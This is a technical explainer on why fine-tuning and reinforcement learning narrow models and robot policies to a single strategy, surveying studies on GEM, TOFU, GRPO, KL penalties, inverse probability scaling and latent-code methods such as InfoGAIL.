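Wu and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, one way to reach a target of 16 from 10, 10, 4 and 6 is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. A program can search for solutions *depth-first*, by following one line of calculation as far as it goes before trying another, or *breadth-first*, by exploring all the lines one step at a time.

They fine-tuned models on about 97,000 depth-first and 65,000 breadth-first solutions, close to the drivers' 60/40 split, then sampled many answers to each new puzzle. On many puzzles, a model used the same method almost every time. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of solution made this less extreme, but the answers to many puzzles were still split very unevenly.

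Some of this unevenness may accurately reflect the training data. Wu and colleagues kept only successful searches, so the proportion of each strategy in the data varies from puzzle to puzzle. If depth-first search succeeds 90% of the time on a certain kind of puzzle and breadth-first search 10%, then 90% of the successful solutions are depth-first, and a model that perfectly matched its data would favour depth-first search on those puzzles.

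But the models probably often favoured the wrong method. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each method and took half of their samples from each. This raised pass@1024 by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and up to 20% on puzzles where one of the methods almost always fails. If the original models had reliably chosen the method that worked, dividing the samples equally would have wasted half of them. Splitting the training data at random also helped in some cases, but less than splitting it by method, so having two models doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

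The training data may encourage this behaviour because each puzzle comes with only one solution. A model can fit the data by becoming confident about depth-first search on some puzzles and breadth-first search on others. Chew Chia and colleagues found the same kind of problem in diffusion policies trained with only one recorded action for each observation.

### How fine-tuning narrows a model's answers

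A language model learns from a huge amount of varied text before fine-tuning begins. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* how fine-tuning with cross-entropy can remove some of this variety.

Suppose a language model scores four possible next tokens and converts the scores into probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the recorded answer uses the third token, one training step raises that token's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It lowers them even when they are good alternatives. For example, if the recorded sentence is "I like coffee", the model becomes less likely to write "I like tea".

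If a question has only one recorded answer, this process can continue until the recorded token has a probability of 1. Several different answers to the same question would stop it earlier, just as the drivers' recordings stop the clone at 60/40. But fine-tuning data often contains only one answer to each question, and training usually goes through the data several times.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of variety in six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and then compared several of its answers to the same prompt using Self-BLEU, a score that is higher when answers share more words and phrases. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made answers more alike in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories.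 That model had already had further training and kept trying to reason step by step.

Narrower answers were usually better. For example, another language model's average rating of Mistral-12B's short stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. Some of the lost variety must have been poor or irrelevant text.

These measurements also don't show that a model is less varied than its training data. If the answers in Alpaca share a style, a model that copies them faithfully will become less varied too. Because each question has only one answer, we can't tell from the data what the right proportions of different answers are.

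### Losses that try to preserve variety

Li and colleagues proposed a different loss called GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization). It lowers the alternatives according to a sharpened version of the model's probabilities, with a temperature β below 1. With β at 0.7, the setting they used in their main experiments, the four-token example changes as follows:

| Token | Probability | Change in score, cross-entropy | Change in score, GEM |
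|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Third (recorded) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

GEM lowers the probability of the strongest alternative token more and that of the rare token less, so the rare token is more likely to remain in the model's output. As β approaches zero, only the most probable token loses probability, and training stops once the recorded token becomes the most probable.

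Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to training with cross-entropy after sharpening the model's probabilities. The trained model then samples from the unsharpened probabilities, which are flatter. If the sharpened probabilities are 95% for the recorded token and 5% for a single alternative, the unsharpened ones are about 89% and 11%.

This means that GEM doesn't aim to match the experts' proportions either. Li and colleagues show that its ideal result is the data's distribution with each probability raised to the power β and rescaled. With β at 0.7, the drivers' 60/40 split becomes about 57/43. If only one answer is recorded, the ideal result still gives it all the probability. The extra variety then depends on training stopping before it reaches that point, as it does in practice.

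Li and colleagues tested GEM on Llama-3.1-8B, using answers written by several language models, including GPT-4. After fine-tuning, the entropy of the model's output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On a set of programming problems, the model solved 32.6% with GEM and 32.7% with cross-entropy when given one attempt at each problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues did not check whether either fine-tuned model reproduced each source model's share of the data.

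Klypa and Cherednichenko tested GEM independently, though as a competitor to their own loss, TOFU. TOFU combines GEM with focal loss, which the Behavior Transformer also used. These are the Self-BLEU scores on short writing prompts for the three models that had not had any training after pretraining:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
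| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 |

GEM kept answers more varied than cross-entropy did, with only slightly lower quality scores. TOFU kept them even more varied. Another loss, λ-PR, produced the most varied answers, but their quality was lower than that of the original models' answers, so a high variety score alone is little evidence that a loss works well.

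The gain that Li and colleagues found in programming did not carry over consistently to mathematics. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three mathematical models and counted the problems that each solved at least once in several attempts. Compared with models trained with cross-entropy, those trained with GEM solved 1 to 4 percentage points more of the difficult problems in Minerva, but 4 to 6 points fewer of the school word problems in GSM8K.

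TOFU solved the most problems in all nine comparisons, but its individual answers were often less accurate. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 88.0% of problems at least once with TOFU and 81.7% with cross-entropy, but only 46.8% of its individual answers were correct with TOFU, compared with 60.1% with cross-entropy. The variety in TOFU's answers helps a user who can check several and keep a correct one, but a user who takes the first answer would do better with cross-entropy.

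## Why does reinforcement learning settle on one strategy?

Behaviour cloning penalises a policy for dropping anything the experts did. Reinforcement learning often starts from a cloned policy, but it replaces the experts' examples with a reward for each attempt, which removes that penalty. Fine-tuning may already have made a language model's answers less varied before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can reduce that variety much further.

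### Why the best mixture is usually no mixture

Suppose the clone at the obstacle goes left in 60% of runs and right in 40%. Runs on the left earn an average reward of 0.80 and runs on the right earn 0.85, perhaps because the road on the right is slightly shorter. If the policy goes left with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.80*p* + 0.85(1 − *p*) = 0.85 − 0.05*p*.

This is a straight line, so it is highest at one end, where *p* is zero. The clone earns 0.82 on average, and a policy that always goes right earns 0.85. Even a gap of 0.0001 would make always going right the best policy.

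Cross-entropy gave a different result because its logarithm makes the loss grow without limit as the probability of either strategy approaches zero. Expected reward is a weighted average of the strategies' rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

If both strategies have exactly the same expected return, every mixture of them does too. The objective then doesn't favour keeping both or dropping one, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

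The argument applies separately to each situation the policy can distinguish. If the camera shows that the right side is blocked, the policy can learn to go left there and still go right everywhere else.

### What chance does to a tie

Training can't compute the expected reward directly, so it samples actions and adjusts the policy after each one. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) sets out a standard version of this update. Each action has a score, and the policy converts the scores into probabilities as a language model does. When the policy tries an action and receives reward *R*, that action's score changes by

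η(1 − π)(*R* − *B*),

and the score of every other action changes by −ηπ(*R* − *B*). Here π is the current probability of the action whose score is changing, η is the step size and *B* is the *baseline*, a number that training subtracts from every reward.

Suppose both sides earn a reward of 1, the baseline is zero and the learning rate η is 0.5. A first run to the left raises the probability of going left from 60% to 69%, while a first run to the right lowers it to 45%. On average, the changes in the gap between the scores cancel out, because the smaller change happens more often. But each run produces only one of these changes, and the next update starts from the new probabilities.

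The probabilities therefore drift, and they tend to get stuck near 0% or 100%. Once the probability of going left reaches 99%, the policy hardly ever goes right, and one successful run on the right only lowers that probability to about 97%.

The baseline strongly affects this process. If it equals the average reward and both sides always earn 1, *R* − *B* is zero and the split stays at 60/40. If each side instead succeeds in 80% of runs, individual rewards differ from the average by chance, and the probabilities wander again.

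*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls an update *committal* if it makes the policy likely to choose the same action again. In tests with three possible actions, low baselines made updates committal, while high ones made the policy less likely to repeat an action. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) shows the same pattern for actions with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A baseline of −4 pushed the policy strongly towards a single action, and a baseline of +4 made the action probabilities more even.

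The type of update also affects whether a policy gets stuck on one action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) considers how quickly a policy would commit to an action if it happened to sample only that action. With the ordinary update, the total probability of the other actions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, so the policy will eventually sample another action. With *natural policy gradient*, a variant that makes larger changes when a probability is small, the probability of the other actions shrinks so fast that the policy may never sample them again, and it can get stuck on a worse action.

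*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correct answers rarely appear equally often in a group, even when the model gives them equal probabilities. For example, if a model gives each of two correct answers a 50% probability, only 27% of eight-sample groups will contain exactly four of each.

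The same paper compares this to a *Pólya urn*. We repeatedly draw a ball from an urn that starts with six left balls and four right balls, each time returning it along with another of the same kind. Over many urns, the average share of left balls stays at 60%, but one urn may settle at 45% and another at 75%. The comparison explains why early luck can have lasting effects, but the urn changes after every draw, whereas GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward.

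### How failures can favour the common strategy

Chance may not be the only cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward systematically favours outcomes that are already common. They give each outcome *i* its own score and follow the exact average update, with no sampling noise. The ratio between two probabilities then changes at the rate

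d/d*t* log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*,

where the *advantage aᵢ* is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability.

Suppose the clone goes left in 45% of runs, goes right in 30% and crashes in 25%. The reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a crash, so the average reward is 0.75 and going left or right has an advantage of 0.25. Left gains on right at a rate of 0.45 × 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.0375, although the two are equally good. If we follow the equation until crashes have fallen to 1%, left's share of the safe runs rises from 60% to 76%. It reaches about 89% when crashes fall to 0.1%.

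Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that this doesn't happen when all rewards are equal, although they say it does. Equal rewards make every advantage zero, so the ratio doesn't change. The feedback occurs only when some worse outcome lowers the average, and it slows as that outcome disappears.

They also call the collapse inevitable under any training algorithm. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with another mathematical model of training. In that model, GRPO gives equally correct answers the same relative push, so their proportions change only through sampling noise. The feedback appears in STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, because STaR gives the more common answer the larger push.

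The two analyses make different assumptions about how an update changes the probabilities. Neither describes a real network exactly, because a network's answers share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

### A penalty for moving away from the clone

Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. For a starting policy π₀, usually the clone, training then maximises

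Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new policy to the clone, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(Σ π(*a*) − 1) and set the slope with respect to each π(*a*) to zero:

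*r*(*a*) − β(log [π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore keeps the clone's proportions but multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At the obstacle, the odds of left against right change from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp((*r*_left − *r*_right)/β).

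The table shows how often the best policy goes left:

| β | Equal rewards | Left 0.80, right 0.85 | Left 0.80, right 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 36% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 1% | below 0.001% |

The penalty favours the clone's own mixture when the strategies earn equal rewards. If one strategy earns more, how far the policy shifts towards it depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, the penalty's weight.

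*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out how large the gap must be for the best strategy to take a share of at least 1 − ε. If that strategy starts with share ν, and every other strategy earns less by at least Δ, it is enough that

Δ/β ≥ log [(1 − ν)(1 − ε) / (νε)].

Δ must be about 5 times β for the right-hand side to go from 40% to 99%, and about 9.2 times β for it to go from 1% to 99%. A strategy that was rare in the demonstrations can therefore reach 99% with a gap less than twice as large as one that started at 40%, if training finds the best policy.

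*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every action that the clone could take keeps a probability above zero. This is true only in a strict sense, since a policy that goes left once in a hundred million runs has lost that strategy for practical purposes.

The direction of the KL divergence matters less here than we might expect. A model too simple to represent both sides tends to settle on one when it minimises the KL divergence from model to data. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this result doesn't carry over directly to a KL penalty added to a reward. The direction changes which policy is best, but that policy can be concentrated or spread out with either direction. According to the abstract, both directions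 tend to give concentrated policies under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers.

If two correct strategies earn equal rewards, those rewards leave the clone's split between them unchanged, whether it is 60/40 or 99/1. If one of the strategies was rare in the clone, neither the reward nor the penalty makes it more common.

### When using both strategies costs accuracy

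The formula assumes that the network can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when it can't. If β is small, a policy that repeats one valid output can then be better than any varied policy the network can represent.

Suppose a robot's network can't switch sharply between the two sides of the obstacle, so it sometimes crashes as long as it uses both. The cloned policy goes left in 57% of runs, goes right in 38%, and crashes in the other 5%. A safe run earns a reward of 1, so this policy averages 0.95, with no penalty for diverging from the clone. A policy that always goes left earns 1, but its KL divergence from the clone is log(1/0.57), or about 0.56. With a penalty weight of β, it scores 1 − 0.56β, which is greater than 0.95 when β is below about 0.09.

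Both sides are equally safe in this example, but training favours dropping one because the network makes mistakes when it uses both. Smooth diffusion and flow policies can have this problem because some noise values lead to actions between the strategies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* presents this collapse to one strategy as a qualitative prediction.

### Three ways to write a solution

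Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, measured how this plays out in language models whose training data they knew completely. They trained models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. Each set had a recognisable format:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a Python function that always has the same name.
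- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved by code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary prose.

Different language models had written the three sets, so this resembles pooling three experts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the school word problems in GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They ran most of the training with the PPO algorithm and tracked how often each model used each format.

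A small model trained on all three formats soon used almost nothing but the Python function. The change happened within the first pass through the problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. Other mixtures also converged on one format, but not always the same one:

| Model | Solutions in pretraining | Format that took over | Position at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | Function | |
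| 150 million | Function, tagged code × 4 | Function | 28% of answers, against 62% for tagged code |
| 150 million | Function, tagged code × 8 | Tagged code | Less accurate than the function format |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose | Least common, and less accurate than the function format |
| 1 billion | Function, prose | Prose | Less accurate than the function format |

"× 4" means that the model went through that set four times during pretraining.

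In the second row, the model settled on the less common format. We would expect this if reward matters more than how common a format is, and in most runs the model settled on the format that had been most accurate after pretraining.

The third row is the exception, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure. The model started with a mix of formats similar to that in the second row, and the function format was again more accurate, but the model switched almost entirely to tagged code. Its final accuracy was lower than the second-row model's, and it fell further near the end of training.

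The equation from Sinha and colleagues suggests one possible reason. Suppose tagged code makes up 62% of answers and is right 20% of the time, the function format makes up 28% and is right 21% of the time, and the other 10% are always wrong. The average reward is then about 0.183. Multiplying each format's advantage by its share gives about 0.011 for tagged code and 0.008 for the function format, so the less accurate format gains share faster at first. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

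A format's accuracy at the start does not reliably predict whether a model will settle on it. The larger models moved to prose even though the function format was more accurate at that point, and they ended up more accurate than the small models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. A format's reward can change as the model gets better at using it.

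Convergence also continued within a single format. A small model trained only on Python functions gradually settled on one way of writing the comment at the top of each function, including the type of quotation mark. These details probably don't affect whether the answer is right, so this may be the kind of drift that happens when alternatives earn the same reward.

### Did the penalty or the algorithm make a difference?

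Zhao and colleagues normally set the KL penalty β to 0.001. At that value, a difference of 0.05 in accuracy between two formats would multiply the odds of the more accurate one over the other by e⁵⁰ in the optimal policy, so the penalty could hardly preserve the less accurate one. Removing the penalty gave similar results.

Raising β to 0.01 preserved some prose answers in the small model trained on all three formats, but the function format still dominated. The model's accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with the weaker penalty.

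With GRPO, models also converged on one format, even with the stronger penalty. Training was less stable, and accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering. In one run, the model seemed to be moving towards prose and then switched to the function format.

Expert iteration caused a much smaller shift. In each round, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from the latest model, removed incorrect and duplicate answers, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They think that returning to the original model each time may preserve variety. The method was also less effective. One model reached 60% accuracy with PPO but remained below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration, so the greater variety under expert iteration may partly reflect less training progress.

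Format is an imperfect stand-in for strategy, because a code solution and a prose solution can follow the same steps, and two prose solutions can use different methods. The experiment shows that a model can lose most of the formats it learned from different sources, but it does not show how many mathematical methods the model loses with them.

### Better first answers, fewer different ones

In the small model trained on all three formats, pass@k with 64 attempts (pass@64) fell slightly towards the end of training, even though single-attempt accuracy rose. With the stronger penalty, pass@64 stayed stable.

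Maximising expected reward can raise the success rate on the first attempt while lowering it over ten attempts. Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 40% only with a table, and the model can't tell which is which. A clone that uses the two methods in those proportions solves 52% of problems on the first attempt and 99.8% within ten. A policy that maximises expected reward always uses algebra, so it solves 60% however many attempts it gets.

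*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model. GRPO substantially improved the first answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every dataset, but the improvement shrank as the number of attempts grew. When correct answers were given less weight in the updates, the trained model performed as well as the original at 256 attempts, but this change risks making training less stable.

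A flat or falling pass@k isn't enough to show that a model has lost strategies. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models whose only worked solutions were Python functions, and pass@64 did not improve in those models either. But the larger models' pass@64 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose after training on easier school problems.

Researchers noticed the value of a varied policy long before they trained language models this way. In 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They trained one network to predict human experts' moves, then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the original network to suggest moves. The researchers presumed that this was because people choose a varied set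 of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

As with TOFU's answers, the variety could be useful because AlphaGo compared several suggestions before choosing one.

### Does training only sharpen the clone?

If reinforcement learning only made likely actions more likely, it would resemble sampling from the clone at a lower temperature. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

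A comparison of the probabilities of all legal moves in each position before and after reinforcement learning showed that a lower temperature described the average change moderately well, but the best-fitting temperature varied considerably between positions.

Shen and colleagues then looked at what happened to the correct move:

- On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three favourites.
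- On harder puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three.
- Also on harder puzzles, it sometimes strengthened a wrong favourite while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

Reinforcement learning can therefore bring back a rare strategy as well as remove one. But the number of puzzles that larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, even though first attempts improved throughout.

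Each puzzle has one best move, so the study can't show what happens to several equally good moves. The most direct evidence would come from positions where two moves are equally strong and human players are divided between them.

Reinforcement learning can settle on a rare strategy only if the model tries it during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it in 3.52% of answers did so in 99.9% after training. One that started at 0.48% reached only 10.0%, and one that had never produced it in 10,000 samples still didn't produce it after training. A group of eight answers has about a 25% chance of including a behaviour at least once if its probability is 3.52% per answer, but only about a 4% chance if its probability is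 0.48%.

The KL formula describes the best policy but doesn't account for the difficulty of reaching it through training. If only one expert in a thousand uses a better strategy, training might make the common strategy almost certain before the better one ever earns a reward.

Rewarding intermediate steps can help. On one AIME problem, rewarding only the final answer raised the success rate of Clay and colleagues' model from 3.9% to 10.2%, while rewarding intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. The researchers designed those rewards for that problem, so the result shows what is possible with very good feedback rather than what is typical.

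### Training on random rewards

A random reward is a useful test because every answer earns the same on average, so any consistent narrowing to fewer answers must come from the training process rather than from differences in reward.

Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open language model, on two sets of questions, using rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. After training on 100 mathematics questions, its output became slightly less varied. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by about two or three points. After training on 10,000 questions on many subjects, its output became much more varied, and its scores on all three tests collapsed.

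Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, became better at mathematics after training with random rewards on a narrow set of questions. Clay and colleagues think it improved because it already favoured correct methods and training made it use them more often. OLMo 3 also became more certain, but its accuracy fell.

These results support the idea that training can narrow a model's behaviour without any useful reward, but they also show that noise doesn't always narrow it. The two sets differed in size as well as breadth, and the model saw each of the 100 questions many more times, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

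### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling* to stop common outcomes from gaining an advantage. It divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives to that outcome. If *S* is the sum of all the outcomes' rewards, the ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*) − (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)*S*.

The second term lowers the probability of whichever outcome is more common. When rewards are not negative, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0.80 and 0.85, the vehicle would go left in 0.80/1.65 = 48.5% of runs. Equal rewards would give a 50/50 split, so the method doesn't preserve the experts' 60/40 split.

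Sinha and colleagues' version of GRPO estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of runs. Suppose six of eight runs go left and two go right, and all earn 1. The scaled rewards are 1/0.75 = 1.33 for left and 1/0.25 = 4 for right, and the group's average is 2. Left is now below average and right is above, so training shifts the policy towards the right.

One experiment varied the number of paths to an outcome while keeping the reward equal. On a small grid, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training, then went to the end point with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. The scaled version kept visiting both, although it still used only a few of the possible paths to each.

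They also tested a language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known set of valid answers. The results show the average share of those answers that the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible causes | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct 3D shapes | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

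FlowRL is another method that tries to match probabilities to rewards. The gains from scaling are large, but Sinha and colleagues don't report the model's score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much variety ordinary GRPO removed and how much it failed to add.

Variety is part of the goal in a search for drug-like molecules, since finding the same molecule again has no value. In one such search, scaling raised the number of different molecules above a quality threshold from 5,695 to 7,371, and from about 1 to 1,478 on a harder version.

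The method depends on how the designer defines an outcome. If every correct answer to a mathematics question counts as the same outcome, the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching that answer. It is also sensitive to the estimate. On the task of finding possible causes, it recovered 17.6% of the answers with groups of four and between 33.1% and 43.9% with groups of 16, depending on the cap on how much scaling could increase a reward.

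GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction, MARA, which changes the objective so that its best policy has several modes. Both methods are based on the idea that the objective causes the problem, whereas a bonus for random exploration only counteracts the problem.

### When people's preferences supply the reward

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. Sinha and colleagues cite several studies that found less varied or more repetitive answers after this training.

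The linear objective can turn a small majority into a large one. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short answer and 45% a long one. In the usual model of such comparisons, the short answer's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model writes each kind half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the short answer about 88% of the time. With β at 0.01, it almost never writes a long answer.

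Neither group is wrong, and the comparisons accurately record their disagreement. But the reward model combines these comparisons into one score for each answer, and training then maximises that score, so the trained model's answers are much less balanced than the preferences were.

### When settling on one strategy helps

Losing a bad strategy is an improvement. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to compute the product of a list of plus and minus ones. The training data mixed long demonstrations, which included every step of the calculation, with short ones, which gave only the answer.

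The long method is easy to learn, but predicting the answer to a list of 50 numbers in one step is extremely hard. After pretraining on data with 25% long demonstrations, the models reproduced this mix, working through the steps to the right answer about 25% of the time and guessing the rest of the time. Their overall accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. When they always took the most probable next token, they guessed every time, and their accuracy was about 50%.

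Reinforcement learning quickly removed the guessing. In the simplest version, each round trains the model on its own correct answers. All the long answers are correct but only half the short ones are, so the odds of a long answer double each round. The share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73%. Once it passes a third, the most probable next token leads to the long method, and accuracy jumps to 100%.

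The gain here comes entirely from dropping one of the two demonstrated strategies, since a program that kept the original mixture would also have kept the guesses.

Robot data can also contain weak strategies, such as the unreliable way of rotating a QR code that Zhang and colleagues restored. Training with a reward for success would favour removing that strategy. But if the policy earns reward only in scenes where neither side is blocked, it also earns nothing extra for being able to reach the delicate tissue from both sides.

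The studies of reinforcement learning cited here used language models, chess, grids and molecules, and none compared how often a robot used each demonstrated strategy before and after training on rewards. The same objective applies to robots, but the speed and extent of any collapse to one strategy could differ, since robots make far fewer attempts and small differences in their success rates are harder to detect.

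## Can several strategies be kept on purpose, and at what cost?

Reinforcement learning can drop a good strategy because the policy earns just as much reward without it. One way to keep the strategy is to give the policy an input that specifies which strategy to follow. The policy then learns how to act under each one, and a person or another program chooses which to use.

Suppose each recording at the obstacle is labelled "left" or "right". A regression policy that receives the label has only one output to learn for each, −1 for "left" and +1 for "right", so its squared error falls from 0.96 to zero. To reproduce the drivers' proportions, a program can choose the label at random before each run, with a 60% chance of "left". If a parked lorry blocks the left side, the program can set the label to "right" instead.

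The expert's name is an easy label to record, but it helps only if each expert is consistent. Labelling by name removes the conflict if six drivers in ten always go left and the other four always go right. But if every driver goes left on 60% of days, a regression policy still outputs −0.2 for each name and crashes. A label for the choice, like the turn commands that Codevilla and colleagues recorded, works in both cases.

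Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, measured how much such labels help. A simulated robot arm had to reach targets in the four quarters of a table. The researchers used 600 demonstrations for each target and ran 400 tests. A clone without labels succeeded in 33.25% of the tests, and 98 of its 133 successes were at the same target. A clone that received a label for each behaviour succeeded in every test.

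### Finding the strategies without labels

Most recordings don't come with labels, so Hsiao and colleagues also trained an encoder to sort the demonstrations into categories. The encoder reads a whole demonstration and picks a category *z*, which the policy receives at every step along with the current situation. Training maximises

Σ log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *z*) − KL(*q*(*z* | demonstration) ‖ *p*(*z*)),

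where *q* is the encoder's choice and *p* is the distribution from which a program will later draw categories.

ACT's latent variable has a similar penalty but covers only one chunk at a time. A category that lasts for the whole run can reduce the loss by more than the penalty it adds. At the three gates, a memoryless clone without a category has an average loss of about 2.02 per run, or 0.67 per gate. With one category for each side, it can predict every turn perfectly. If the two categories are equally likely under *p*, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. At a single gate, the category would reduce the loss by 0.67 but add a penalty of 0.69, so the clone would do slightly better without it.

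On the robot arm, the clone with discovered categories succeeded in 98% of tests, almost as often as the one with true labels. A version with a continuous code drawn at random from a bell curve succeeded in 49.5%. Its success rate rose to 77.25% when the researchers got the code by encoding a successful demonstration instead.

The designer still has to choose the number of categories. With too few, the encoder grouped similar behaviours together, and with too many, it found every behaviour but split some of them into several categories. The demonstrations all came from programs with clearly different behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works with people, whose strategies may overlap.

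*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) discovered strategies in human driving. It extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy in a simulator while a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the experts'. InfoGAIL draws a code *c* before each run and keeps it fixed until the run ends.

The policy could simply ignore this code. To prevent that, a third network, *Q*, tries to work out the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns a reward when *Q* succeeds. The reward is based on

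*L* = average of log *Q*(*c* | behaviour) + *H*(*c*),

where *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the codes. *L* is never more than the mutual information between the code and the behaviour. With two equally likely codes, *H*(*c*) is 0.69. If the policy behaves the same way for both, *Q* can only guess, and *L* is at most zero. If each code produces a clearly different behaviour, *L* can reach 0.69.

The human drivers passed another car on either side, or took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane. Without labels, InfoGAIL learned to use one code for each option. *Q* identified the correct side for 81.9% of moments from the human passing demonstrations. K-means clustering was right 55.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and a network trained with the true labels was right 90.8% of the time.

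A policy trained with GAIL without a latent code passed the other car on the right and then suddenly swung to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scored single moments instead of whole runs. The policy could therefore combine parts of two strategies in one run.

InfoGAIL needs a simulator or some other safe place to practise, whereas behaviour cloning needs only recordings. The designer must also fix the proportions of the codes in advance. If two equally likely codes each stand for one side of the obstacle, the clone will go left half the time, even if the experts went left 60% of the time. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes a closely related method that also uses mutual information to prevent collapse to one mode.

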